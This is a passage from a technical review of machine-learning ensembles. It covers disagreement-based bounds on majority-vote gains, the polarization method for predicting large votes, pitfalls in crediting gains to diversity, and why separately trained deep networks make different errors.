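| Trio B | 1.07 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Error rates of 10, 30 and 35 percent, independent errors | 1.03 | 0.40 | −5 |

In the first row, the members' average error rate is 0.4, and two different members disagree on 60 percent of inputs. The expected disagreement is two thirds of that, or 0.4, so the DER is 1. The vote's error rate is 0.1, so the EIR is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The theorem bounds the EIR between 0 and 1, so the bound holds but gives little information about the size of the gain.

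All the ensembles in the table are competent except the one with a vote accuracy of 0.4, whose EIR is below the lower limit of −0.33. Among the competent ones, a higher DER doesn't always mean a higher EIR. Trios A and B have the same DER, but B's EIR is twice as high, because the DER depends only on how often pairs of classifiers disagree and on average accuracy.

The theorem is also weaker for more classes, because its lower limit is positive only if the DER is above 1 for two classes, 1.25 for three and 1.44 for ten. A DER below 1 doesn't guarantee a small gain, although Theisen and colleagues treat 1 as the dividing line between small and large gains. The ensemble with a vote accuracy of 0.8 halves its members' error rate with a DER of 0.67. The upper limit is informative mainly when the DER is very low. At a DER of 0.1, for example, voting can remove at most a tenth of the average member's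 errors.

### Tests on networks and forests

Theisen and colleagues tested both the assumption and the bounds on a range of ensembles.

| Members | Source of differences | Ensemble size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, an image network | Random starts | 5 | CIFAR-10 |
| BERT, a language network | Random starts | 25 | Seven GLUE tasks |
| ResNet20, an image network | Bayesian sampling | 100 | CIFAR-10 |
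| CNN-LSTM, a text network | Bayesian sampling | 100 | IMDB |
| Random-feature classifiers | Random features and bagging | 30 | MNIST, QSAR, Thyroid |
| Decision trees | Random forest | 100 | MNIST, QSAR, Thyroid |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and IMDB contains film reviews. QSAR covers chemical toxicity, and Thyroid covers thyroid disease. The MNIST tests used only 5,000 training images. A random-feature classifier passes its input through a fixed layer of random weights and trains only a simple classifier on the result. Bayesian sampling draws networks from the probability distribution over weights given the training data. The ensemble sizes come from the paper's overview, but its appendix gives 20 trees per forest and 100 random-feature classifiers for the competence test.

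Theisen and colleagues found that competence held on nearly all their test data. For ResNet18, it also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of test images, and on the corrupted images they tried. The exceptions were fine-tuned BERT ensembles, which slightly violated the condition on two of the seven GLUE tasks, MRPC and SST-2. They suggest this could be noise from small data sets.

They then varied the members' capacity, by changing network width, the number of random features or the number of leaves per tree, and compared DER with EIR. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two, both on the Thyroid data.

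These correlations are much higher than most that Kuncheva and Whitaker found for older diversity measures. But DER and EIR have the same denominator, so changes in the average error rate can make them rise and fall together even if disagreement and the gain are only weakly related. Each correlation also covers only one kind of model on one data set. The best-fitting lines differed between random forests and random-feature classifiers on the same data, and several were far from the line in the theorem. The DER of one kind of model is therefore a poor predictor of another's EIR. Theisen and colleagues say their theory can't explain this effect of architecture.

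They also compared their upper bound on the vote's error rate with the C-bound. Theirs was tighter in every case except random forests on MNIST, and did particularly well on tasks with few classes.

### Why interpolating networks gain less

In these experiments, the clearest difference was between models that interpolate, meaning they make no errors on their training data, and models that don't. As the random-feature classifiers grew, DER and EIR rose to a peak at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the classifiers first interpolate, and then fell. The DER dropped below 1 for large enough classifiers.

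For ResNet18, Theisen and colleagues varied the width of the networks and the batch size, the number of training examples used for each weight update. They trained one set of networks with a constant learning rate and another with a rate that dropped to a tenth after 75 of 100 passes through the data. Only ensembles of interpolating networks had a DER below 1, and not all of them did. In places, the DER was high at the interpolation threshold and much lower just beyond it. Interpolating ensembles also had a lower EIR.

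Fine-tuned BERT followed the same pattern, with a DER below 1 and a low EIR on all seven GLUE tasks. These networks are large compared with the GLUE training sets and can easily fit them perfectly. The Bayesian ensembles, whose members by design don't interpolate, had a DER above 1 and a high EIR on both CIFAR-10 and IMDB. This comparison is less controlled than the one within ResNet18, because the Bayesian ensembles also differed in architecture, ensemble size and training method.

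Random forests were the exception. Their DER and EIR also rose until the trees fit their training data, but then stayed constant instead of falling. A tree stops growing once each of its leaves contains training examples of only one class. Allowing more leaves then changes nothing, so a tree can reach the interpolation threshold but, unlike a wide network, can't go far beyond it.

An ensemble with a low EIR can still be more accurate than one with a high EIR. If members err on 20 percent of inputs and the EIR is 0.4, the vote errs on 12 percent. If members err on 5 percent and the EIR is 0.1, the vote errs on 4.5 percent. Networks that interpolate may gain less from voting partly because each is already accurate. The experiments measure how much voting improves a given kind of network, so a high EIR is no reason to choose weaker networks.

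Dern et al. (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, found a related limit by mathematical analysis. For a class of models with more parameters than they need to fit the data, an ensemble and a single large model perform almost equally well on new inputs. However, they compare an ensemble with a larger model, while the EIR compares it with its own members.

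### Predicting a large vote from three networks

The bounds are too loose to estimate how well an actual ensemble will perform. In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) tested ResNet18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 and found that both the C-bound and the 2023 bound were much higher than the members' average error rate. With ten classes and a DER of 1, the formula for the 2023 bound gives 1.8 times that average.

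Their remedy is a quantity they call polarization:

polarization = P(W > 1/2) / average of W²

With two classes and an odd number of members, polarization is the vote's error rate divided by the double fault, where a member can be paired with itself. It ranges from 0 to 4 and is at most 2 for competent ensembles. Trios A and B have polarizations of 1.29 and 0.43, so polarization captures a difference that their pairwise tables miss. But it does so by including the vote's error rate, so measuring it requires labels and the members' votes.

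Polarization would be useful for prediction if it were the same for many ensembles, and Kim and colleagues found that it varied little. They measured it for several image networks, including VGG11, DenseNet40 and three sizes of ResNet, under many training settings. For interpolating networks on various data sets, it was below 4/3 in all but one case. They conjecture that 4/3 is an upper limit for independently trained interpolating networks, which they call the "neural polarization law".

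The evidence for this law is empirical. One of the paper's theorems bounds polarization by the larger of 4/3 and a second number that depends on a sample of labeled inputs. But the theorem applies to any kind of classifier, and its bound can exceed 4/3, so it doesn't explain why neural networks should stay below 4/3.

If polarization is about 4/3, we can estimate the error rate of a large vote from a few members. Let e be the members' average error rate and d the mean disagreement between two different members. For N members and two classes:

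vote's error rate ≈ 4/3 × [e − ½ × (1 − 1/N) × d]

With more classes, the formula also needs a correction for pairs of members that give different wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimate all these quantities from three networks.

For example, if each network errs on 10 percent of inputs and any two disagree on 10 percent, the estimated error rate of a majority vote is 8.9 percent for three networks, 8.0 percent for five and 6.9 percent for 25. Adding more networks can't bring the estimate below 6.7 percent, so most of the possible improvement comes from the first few.

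Kim and colleagues compared such estimates with the actual error rates of ResNet18 ensembles on four image data sets and MobileNet ensembles on MNIST. The estimates were close whether they used a polarization of 4/3 or the value measured on three networks. This makes the method much more practical than the older bounds for deciding whether to train more networks of the same kind.

The method still depends on polarization staying roughly constant as the ensemble grows, which isn't true of all classifiers. For example, if members with an error rate of 10 percent made independent errors, any two would disagree on 18 percent of inputs. The formula would then predict an error rate of 1.3 percent for a very large ensemble, but the true rate would approach zero.

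Adding voters does not always improve an ensemble. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, considered ensembles that draw an odd number of classifiers at random for each input. Any number of voters can be best, depending on how often each possible number of classifiers is wrong on the same input. For instance, in the arrangement with a vote accuracy of 0.4, one randomly drawn voter is right 60 percent of the time, so one voter is better than all three.

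Kim and colleagues also corrected a technical problem with the definition of competence. For t = 1/2, an ensemble fails the definition if exactly half its members are wrong on even one input, and such inputs are common when the number of members is even. They proved that both 2023 bounds on the vote's error rate still hold under a slightly weaker condition, as long as the right class never ties with a wrong class at half the votes each.

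### Later tests of DER and competence

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff*, used DER and EIR to study a training method that makes networks less sensitive to small changes in their weights. Such networks sit in flatter regions of the loss and often do better on new inputs. Lu and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, varied how strongly the method favored flatness, and tested the ensembles on corrupted images.

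As the networks became flatter, each became more accurate, but their DER and EIR both fell. Two other diversity measures on CIFAR-10 also fell. This supports the link between DER and EIR in a new setting, where the training method changed instead of the capacity. However, these ensembles averaged the networks' logits instead of taking a majority vote, so the result does not directly test the 2023 theorem.

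Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, applied competence to groups of patients. They trained ensembles of 21 classifiers to detect disease in medical images, and focused on recall, the share of ill patients that a classifier correctly identifies, in groups with few examples. Among the ill patients in one group, recall equals accuracy, so the first theorem applies to them separately. If the ensemble is competent on those patients, its recall is at least as high as its average member's.

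A vote can help overall and still harm a small group, so checking each group matters. When members are usually wrong about a group's ill patients, voting can make the errors more consistent, as it did for the dogs in the earlier example. Rystrøm and colleagues found that violations of competence were large when recall was below 0.5 and much smaller above it, so they adjust every member to reach a minimum recall in each group.

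Their proof that a recall above 0.5 is enough assumes that members err independently. This is unlikely for their ensembles, whose members share one pretrained network and differ only in the final layers and the data used to train those layers. Recall measured on a small group may also not carry over to other patients. By their formula, with 60 ill patients in both the validation and test sets, a member needs a recall of about 0.65 in validation for 95 percent confidence that its recall in testing will be at least 0.5. Competence also doesn't ensure equal treatment, because voting can improve recall more in one group than in another.

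### From the average member to the best member

EIR measures the gain over the average member, and neither theorem guarantees a gain over the best one. By the definition of EIR, the vote beats its best member only if:

EIR > 1 − (best member's error rate / average error rate)

The last ensemble in the three-voter table, whose voters have error rates of 10, 30 and 35 percent, would need an EIR above 0.6. It is competent and its DER is slightly above 1, but its EIR is only 0.40.

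The upper limit on EIR does give a quick way to rule out some ensembles. Since the gain over the average member can't exceed the expected disagreement, the vote can't beat the best member unless

expected disagreement > average error rate − best member's error rate

Suppose one network errs on 4 percent of inputs and the members err on 12 percent on average. If the expected disagreement is below 8 percent, the gap between those error rates, the vote cannot beat that network. Above 8 percent, the vote could still lose, as it does in the uneven ensemble above, where the expected disagreement is 26 percent and the gap is 15 points.

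When all members are equally accurate, an ensemble with any EIR above zero beats its best member. Deep ensembles should usually be close to this case because their members share an architecture and training data. Pools that mix strong and weak models are not close to it, and a high DER in such a pool may mean only that the weak models often disagree with the strong ones.

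## How can a gain be credited to diversity rather than to better members?

Among many ensembles formed from a set of trained networks, the more diverse ones may gain more without diversity being the cause. The diversity measure may contain the gain it is supposed to predict, or the members' accuracy may affect both diversity and the gain.

### Measures that contain the gain

If we define diversity as an ensemble's gain over its average member, it predicts that gain perfectly on any data, even when voting makes the ensemble worse than its average member.

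*When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?* (Bian and Chen, 2019) defines diversity for votes between two classes as half the difference between the ensemble's margin and its members' average margin, where a right answer has a margin of 1 and a wrong one −1. This equals the members' average error minus the ensemble's error. Bian and Chen tested the measure by correlating it with that same difference in error in bagged and boosted ensembles of neural networks. It did better than twelve older measures, but that result was almost guaranteed because the measure was being compared with itself.

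They also tried to find out when more diversity helps, using a bound on an ensemble's error on new inputs that depends on the training example with the smallest margin. They concluded that more diversity helps only in certain ranges of their measure, and the two ranges they single out are negative. The measure is negative when the vote is wrong, and it then equals minus the share of members that are right. An increase from −0.4 to −0.1 therefore means that the share of right members falls from 40 to 10 percent. The bound also assumes that the ensemble gets every training example right, so it doesn't cover these cases.

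Another of their experiments better shows how to run a fair test. They pruned ensembles with one fixed procedure and changed only the diversity measure that guided it. With bagged naive Bayes classifiers, a simple probabilistic kind, their measure did not differ significantly from any of the twelve others on any of 14 data sets.

The Jensen gap is also, by definition, the ensemble's gain over its average member loss. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) plot each ensemble's average member loss against its Jensen gap, which shows whether a better ensemble has better members or a larger gap. This use is sound, but correlating the gap with the gain over the average loss would be circular.

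Some measures contain only part of the gain. In the earlier formula for a vote of three, if the best member's accuracy is fixed, a higher double fault lowers the gain over that member unless the all-wrong rate rises enough to offset it. A negative correlation between double fault and gain is therefore partly arithmetic, as *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* points out.

Measuring diversity on half of the labeled inputs and the gain on the other half doesn't solve this. A diversity measure that equals the gain on the first half will still predict the gain on the second, because the ensemble performs similarly on both.

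### Weak members disagree more

Here are two ensembles of three whose members all err independently:

| | Ensemble 1 | Ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' accuracies | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 |
| Mean disagreement (right or wrong) | 0.18 | 0.447 |
| Majority vote's accuracy | 0.972 | 0.800 |
| Gain over the average member | +0.072 | +0.100 |
| Gain over the best member | +0.072 | −0.100 |

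Ensemble 2 has more than twice the disagreement, but only because two of its members are weaker. In a pool of such ensembles, disagreement would correlate positively with the gain over the average member and negatively with the gain over the best member. We can't infer from either correlation what would happen if the members' errors overlapped less while their accuracies stayed the same.

In practice, measures of diversity and accuracy can overlap almost completely. For the language models in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, the rank correlation between an ensemble's mean disagreement and its mean accuracy on MMLU-Pro was −0.93.

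### What should the ensemble have to beat?

The average member is the right baseline for someone who can't tell which members are better. But replacing a good member with a poor one can increase the ensemble's gain over this baseline, as the table shows. Dietterich's baseline, the best member, suits someone deciding whether to run all three trained networks or only one.

Someone who has not yet trained anything could instead use the whole budget for one larger network. The comparison then depends on what we hold equal. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) compared ensembles with single networks of the same family at equal total computation on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, averaging the members' logits. The ensembles were more accurate at large budgets and less accurate at small ones. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) compared one wide network with several thinner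 ones that together used the same memory, and again splitting helped only when the budget was large enough, so a test at one budget is not enough.

Comparing an ensemble with a single larger network also helps test whether diversity explains the ensemble's gain. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that, on inputs unlike the training data, an ensemble's diversity was highly correlated with the relative improvement of a single larger network, by any diversity metric they tried. So even if an ensemble's gain is correlated with its diversity, the gain may not require an ensemble.

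If we choose the best member by its accuracy on the test inputs and use that accuracy as the baseline, the baseline will tend to be too high, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose three networks all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and we test them on 400 inputs. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of two percentage points, so if their errors are independent, the highest of the three will average about 81.7 percent. A vote with a true accuracy of 81 percent would then usually seem less accurate than the best member.

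We can choose the best member on one set of inputs and compare it with the ensemble on another. This makes the baseline easier to beat, because the chosen member is sometimes not the best one on the new inputs. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, this change raised the share of three-model votes that beat their best member on MMLU-Pro from about 10 to 16 percent. A user would have to choose a member before knowing how it scores on new inputs, so the figure from separate inputs should be the main result, with the same-inputs figure beside it.

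### Comparing ensembles of equally accurate members

The simplest way to separate diversity from accuracy is to compare only ensembles whose members are about equally accurate. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) did this with image classifiers in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, limiting their main comparison to models with an ImageNet accuracy of 74 to 78 percent. They paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with models that differed from it increasingly, first in random initialization, then in training settings, architecture, training objective, and finally training data.

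When two models were trained more differently, it was more common for exactly one of them to be right, and the pair gained more over its members' mean accuracy. ResNet-50, at 76.5 percent, and ALIGN, at 75.5 percent, reached 83.4 percent together. All members were within four points of each other, so measuring a pair's gain against its better member instead of the mean would lower it by at most two points.

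Although the models were equally accurate, the ones that differed most from ResNet-50, including ALIGN, had been trained on different and much larger data sets. Pairing them with ResNet-50 could therefore draw on more information than pairing two networks trained only on ImageNet. The experiment is good evidence that different errors help when accuracy is equal, but it doesn't show whether we could produce such errors without new data.

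Abe and colleagues (2023) matched members differently. They built ensembles of mixed architectures by drawing four networks at random from the same performance band of a large pool, then compared them with single-architecture ensembles that had the same average member loss. The mixed ensembles generally did slightly better. On ImageNet, however, they had 427 mixed ensembles and only three single-architecture ones, so the result depends heavily on those three.

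### Voting or averaging

By majority vote, with a coin toss for disagreements, ResNet-50 and ALIGN could not have beaten ResNet-50. They did so because Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues let the models' confidence decide. Let m be the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two models is right, and r the share of those inputs that the ensemble gets right. If we leave out inputs that both models get wrong, then:

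gain over the average member = m × (r − ½)

With m = 0.2, the gain is six points if r is 0.8 and zero if r is 0.5. In their experiments, r also rose as training methods diverged, so a test that measures only disagreement cannot fully explain the larger gains.

Averaging also makes the result depend on how confident each model generally is. In the report's first example of averaging, one network's "cat" probability of 0.9 outweighed two networks that favored "dog". If that network is overconfident and should have given "cat" 0.65, the average would favor "dog". Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues therefore adjusted every model by temperature scaling before averaging. Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a constant, which changes its confidence but not its chosen class. If the test compares losses, the single-network baseline needs the same adjustment. Otherwise, the ensemble may have a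 lower loss only because averaging reduced overconfidence.

### Adjusting for accuracy statistically

If a pool contains too few equally accurate models to match, one can instead estimate how much of the gain, and how much of the diversity measure, is explained by the members' accuracies. The unexplained parts are then correlated with each other. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* does this with ranks, adjusting for the best member's accuracy and the mean accuracy.

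The best and mean accuracy don't fully describe an ensemble of three members. Suppose one ensemble has accuracies of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.70 and another has 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, all with independent errors. Both have a best accuracy of 0.95 and a mean of 0.80, but the second has more disagreement (0.352 compared with 0.332) and a more accurate vote (0.932 compared with 0.905). After adjusting for best and mean accuracy, disagreement would seem to help, although the errors are equally independent in both ensembles.

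Adjusting for every member's accuracy is therefore better. In the audit, this adjustment weakened the correlation between double fault and the gain over the best member from −0.40 to −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

Adding more diversity measures doesn't help much. After a linear adjustment for mean accuracy, the residual of the double fault is exactly minus half the residual of the disagreement, because an identity links both measures to mean accuracy. Once one is included, the other adds no information. Adjusting for accuracy also doesn't remove other differences between models, such as their training data.

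### Changing diversity on purpose

We can also train ensembles that differ only in how strongly the training encourages diversity. Abe and colleagues did this in 2023 with 574 ensembles. In one of their four methods, the networks train together to minimize:

average loss + γ × Jensen gap

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training. A negative γ rewards a larger gap, and a positive γ penalizes it. Architecture, data and the number of members stay the same, so the result can't come from a pool that happens to mix strong and weak models.

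The intervention still changes the members. Suppose ordinary training gives an average loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.10, so the ensemble's loss is 0.40. With a negative γ, the gap might grow to 0.15 while the average loss rises to 0.58, for an ensemble loss of 0.43. Diversity increased, but the ensemble got worse because the average loss rose by more than the gap. The experiment tests whether training for diversity improves an ensemble, a practical question for anyone building one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity at fixed accuracy. In the study itself, encouraging diversity tended to help ensembles of small networks and harm those of large ones.

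Researchers who intervene on diversity need to check that the change holds on new inputs, since networks can learn to disagree only on the training data. Abe and colleagues confirmed that a negative γ increased diversity on test data too.

### Many ensembles from few networks

Thirty networks can form 4,060 different ensembles of three, but these ensembles are not independent observations because each network belongs to 406 of them. One unusual network therefore affects a tenth of the sample, and a standard significance test on all 4,060 would greatly overstate the certainty.

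*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* resamples the models to check how much its result depends on which ones are in the pool. It draws 30 models at random with replacement, discards duplicates, and recalculates the correlation using only the ensembles whose members were all drawn. It repeats this 1,000 times. A simpler check is to leave out one model at a time. For researchers who train their own networks, the cleanest option is to use each network in only one ensemble, so that 30 networks give ten separate ensembles of three.

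The number of test inputs also limits how certain we can be of a gain. Suppose that, on 500 inputs, the vote corrects the best member 12 times and wrongly overrules it 8 times. The gain is 4 inputs, or 0.8 percentage points, but its standard error is about √20 inputs, or 0.9 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

### What to report

- The accuracy of every member and of the ensemble on the same test inputs.
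- The gains over the average and best members separately, and which data determined the best member.
- The formula for diversity, whether it uses labels, and how the ensemble combines its members' outputs.
- The result for one larger network, and whether it matches the ensemble in computation, memory or training cost.
- The number of separately trained networks, with the uncertainty from both networks and test inputs.
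- For an intervention, the change in the members' average loss next to the change in diversity.

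## Why do separately trained deep networks make different errors?

Random forests are designed to make their trees differ, which leaves each tree somewhat less accurate. The networks in a deep ensemble have the same architecture and learn from the same data by the same procedure, with no step added to make them differ. They still make different errors, and averaging their predictions usually improves accuracy.

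Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) described the standard method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, mainly to improve networks' estimates of their own uncertainty. Each network starts from random weights and learns from the whole training set in a random order. The ensemble averages the networks' probabilities. The paper's recommended default is five networks. An optional step also trains each network on inputs altered slightly to raise its loss.

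This method is odd by the standards of older ensemble methods. An algorithm that always finds the single best solution would return the same classifier all five times, so it would need bagging or some other change to produce different ones. Neural networks can finish training at many different solutions, which was Dietterich's computational reason for combining them. But Dietterich was thinking of searches that get stuck before they reach a good solution, whereas modern networks often fit every training example. The question is why networks that all fit the training data perfectly make different errors on new inputs.

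### Separate runs and points near one solution

We can picture each setting of a network's weights as a point on a landscape, with the training loss as its height. Training moves downhill until it reaches a low region. Two runs can end at different points and still produce the same classifier, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its output. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared the networks' predictions as well as their weights.

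They measured disagreement as the share of test images to which two networks assign different classes. They divided this share by the networks' error rate, because less accurate networks can disagree on more images. The resulting ratio is close to the DER, except that a network is never paired with itself. It is zero for identical networks and at most 1.9 for two networks that each err independently on 10 percent of images.

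"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" (Fort et al., 2019) compared separately trained networks with networks derived from a single training run. The single-run methods included saving the network at different times during training, moving its final weights in random directions, and drawing new weights from a distribution fitted to the last part of the run. Networks from a single run made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. Moving the weights further increased disagreement mainly by making the networks less accurate. Separately trained networks disagreed much more at the same accuracy.

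Averaging separate runs also improved accuracy more than averaging networks near one solution. Fort and colleagues found that the two approaches could complement each other. However, *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* later found that ordinary deep ensembles, once large enough, consistently did better on data like the training data than ensembles of Bayesian networks, which add variation around each solution. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of uncertainty methods, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the gold standard and attribute their strength to the variety of solutions that separate runs find.

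Separate runs are also almost equally accurate. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Picard in which the accuracies of 50 ImageNet networks that differed only in random seed all fell within half a percentage point. It also cites a 2023 study by Jordan in which the seeds that did better on one test set did no better, on average, on another. A deep ensemble tested on data like its training data therefore improves on its best member by nearly as much as on its average member.

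### Different features from the same data

Two networks can disagree without their average being any better, so disagreement alone doesn't explain why averaging helps. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, propose that most images contain several features that are each enough to identify the class, and that each network learns only some of them. They call such data "multi-view". A car, for example, can be recognized by its wheels, headlights or windows.

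Their simplest example has two classes with two features each, such as cars with wheels and headlights, and cats with eyes and ears. In 80 percent of images, both features of the right class are visible. In the other 20 percent, one of the two is missing, and each is equally likely to be the missing one. Every image also contains a feature from the other class at a tenth of the usual strength.

The network first learns one of each class's two features, and its random start determines which one. This is enough to classify 90 percent of the training images, which include all those with both features and half of those with one. These images then contribute almost nothing to further learning, and the remaining 10 percent are too few for the network to learn the missing features, so it memorizes those images instead. It therefore reaches 100 percent accuracy on the training images but only 90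 percent on new ones.

For example, a photo of a car from the front might show no wheels, and headlights that look slightly like a cat's eyes. The table shows how two networks that learned different car features score this photo.

| Features the network learned | Score for "car" | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels and eyes | 0 | 0.1 |
| Headlights and eyes | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two networks | 0.5 | 0.1 |

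The average is right because the network that recognizes headlights is much more confident than the one that doesn't. An ensemble of a few networks fails on an image with one visible feature only if none of them learned that feature. Its expected error rate is therefore 10 percent for one network, 5 percent for two and about 0.6 percent for five.

In this example, a majority vote among any odd number of networks would leave the expected error rate at 10 percent. Each network is right with probability one half on images with one visible feature, so the majority would also be right with probability one half on those images.

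Allen-Zhu and Li prove a more general version for a large number of classes. They assume that each class has two features unrelated to those of other classes, and that a small share μ of images show only one of them strongly. Each network is a two-layer convolutional network, which scans an image patch by patch, and the training set has only a few single-feature images per class. With high probability, every network fits the training data perfectly but misclassifies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new images. Averaging the raw class scores of a modest number of networks cuts the error rate to at most 0.01μ. All the networks have nearly the same error rate, so the ensemble is more accurate than even its best member.

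### Evidence for the multi-view account

To test whether real networks behave this way, Allen-Zhu and Li trained image networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Network | Single network | Average of ten | Several trained as one | One distilled from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 79.0 |
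| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 81.8 | 83.8 |

The accuracy of single ResNet-34 networks had a standard deviation of only 0.43 points, so the ensemble, which gained about 5 points, almost certainly beat the best of the ten networks too.

The fourth column gives results for the summed outputs of ten networks (four for ResNet-28-10, because of memory limits), trained together as one large model. This model has as many parameters as an ensemble of the same number of networks, but it did little or no better than a single network, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come from size alone. For simpler models that only learn weights for a fixed set of random features, however, training the sum directly worked better than averaging separately trained models.

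The last column gives results for distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities instead of the labels. In the multi-view account, those probabilities carry some information about features that a network trained on labels would not have learned. Distillation recovered a large part of the ensemble's gain in a single network, so one network can hold more of the useful features than it learns in ordinary training.

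If distilled networks have already learned most of the features, averaging them should help less. Averaging ten distilled ResNet-28-2 networks raised accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 4.8 points for ten ordinary ones. Allen-Zhu and Li say that ensembles of distilled networks did not outperform the original ensembles, but on CIFAR-100 the distilled ensembles were slightly more accurate for three of the six architectures.

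Averaging gave no consistent improvement on artificial inputs drawn from bell-shaped distributions, which lack the multi-view structure. Single networks varied more in accuracy on these inputs than on CIFAR-100, so averaging out random variation isn't enough to explain the gains on photographs. In another experiment, networks received only an eighth of a pretrained network's internal signals. A single ResNet-28-2 lost about 5 points of accuracy but an ensemble lost less than 2, which suggests that different parts of the signal are each enough to classify many images.

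This evidence is indirect. The theorem assumes the multi-view structure and applies to much simpler networks than those in the experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li show that ten networks rely on different parts of some real photographs of cars, but they don't measure how much of the ensemble's gain comes from combining these features.

### Why resampling the training data hurts

Bagging improves ensembles of decision trees. To test whether it also improves deep ensembles, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, compared ensembles of four or five networks that differed in their random initial weights, their training samples, or both. The table shows accuracy in percent.

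| Data and network | Single network | Random starts | Bagging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Ensembles whose networks differed only in their random starts performed best every time. In the last row, the bagged ensemble was even less accurate than a single network trained on all the data.

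Bagging trains each network on only about 63 percent of the distinct training examples, some of them repeated. To test whether the missing examples or the repeats lowered accuracy, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 63 percent of the images without repeats. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with bagging, which suggests that the missing examples were the cause.

Bagging also did not produce more useful differences between networks than random starts did. For 89.9 percent of CIFAR-10 images, at least one of the four networks was right with either method. On ImageNet with Network in Network, that share fell from 73.6 percent with random starts to 67.8 percent with bagging.

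However, missing data can't be the whole explanation. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from resampling over simpler methods.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a reason. They gave the training examples random weights instead of leaving any out, and trained several networks with different seeds for each set of weights. This let them split the spread of the predicted probabilities into a part due to the data and a part due to the seed. The part due to the data was smaller on all four tasks:

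| Task | Spread from data, relative to spread from seeds |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 |
| News topics | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 |

These ratios are probably too high. They are based on only ten seeds for each set of weights, and four on ImageNet, so the part attributed to the data still includes some variation between seeds. The spread of probabilities is also not the same as a difference in errors. Still, the result fits the earlier experiments, since bagging makes each network worse and adds less variation than the random start already provides. An ordinary decision-tree algorithm has no random start, so it can gain more from resampling.

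### Changing the architecture, objective or data

Networks can differ in much more than their seeds. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues call the share of images that exactly one of two networks gets right their "error inconsistency". The table shows some of their ImageNet results from averaging a standard ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 76.5 percent, with a second network. The last column is in percentage points, and the others are in percent.

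| Second network | Main difference | Its accuracy | Error inconsistency | Pair's accuracy | Gain over the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random start | 76.2 | 8.5 | 77.3 | 0.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.9 | 11.4 | 78.7 | 1.8 |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6 | 12.8 | 78.4 | 1.9 |
| ALIGN | Objective and data | 75.5 | 23.0 | 83.4 | 6.9 |
| CLIP-S | Objective and data | 63.3 | 26.8 | 78.0 | 1.5 |
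| MPL | Training method and data | 90.2 | 17.4 | 89.0 | −1.3 |

SimCLR first learns to match altered copies of the same image, while ALIGN and CLIP learn to match images with text. MPL learns partly from labels that another network assigns to a very large set of unlabeled images.

CLIP-S is the most surprising case. It was 13 points less accurate than ResNet-50, but adding it helped more than adding a second ResNet-50. The reason is how often each network is right where the better one is wrong. If m is the error inconsistency and g is the gap between the two accuracies, this share is:

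share that only the weaker network gets right = (m − g)/2

The share is about 7 percent of images for CLIP-S and 11 percent for ALIGN, compared with about 4 percent for the second ResNet-50. When ResNet-50 is paired with MPL, it is the weaker network, and it alone is right on only about 2 percent of images. Adding ResNet-50 can therefore correct few of MPL's errors but can overturn many of MPL's correct predictions, and the pair did worse than MPL alone.

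As with ALIGN, the gain from CLIP-S depended on favoring the more confident network when the two disagreed. When two networks had learned from different data and only one was right, the correct one tended to be more confident. Two ResNet-50s showed no such pattern. In a similar pair, a CLIP network did better on human-made objects and a ResNet-50 on nature images.

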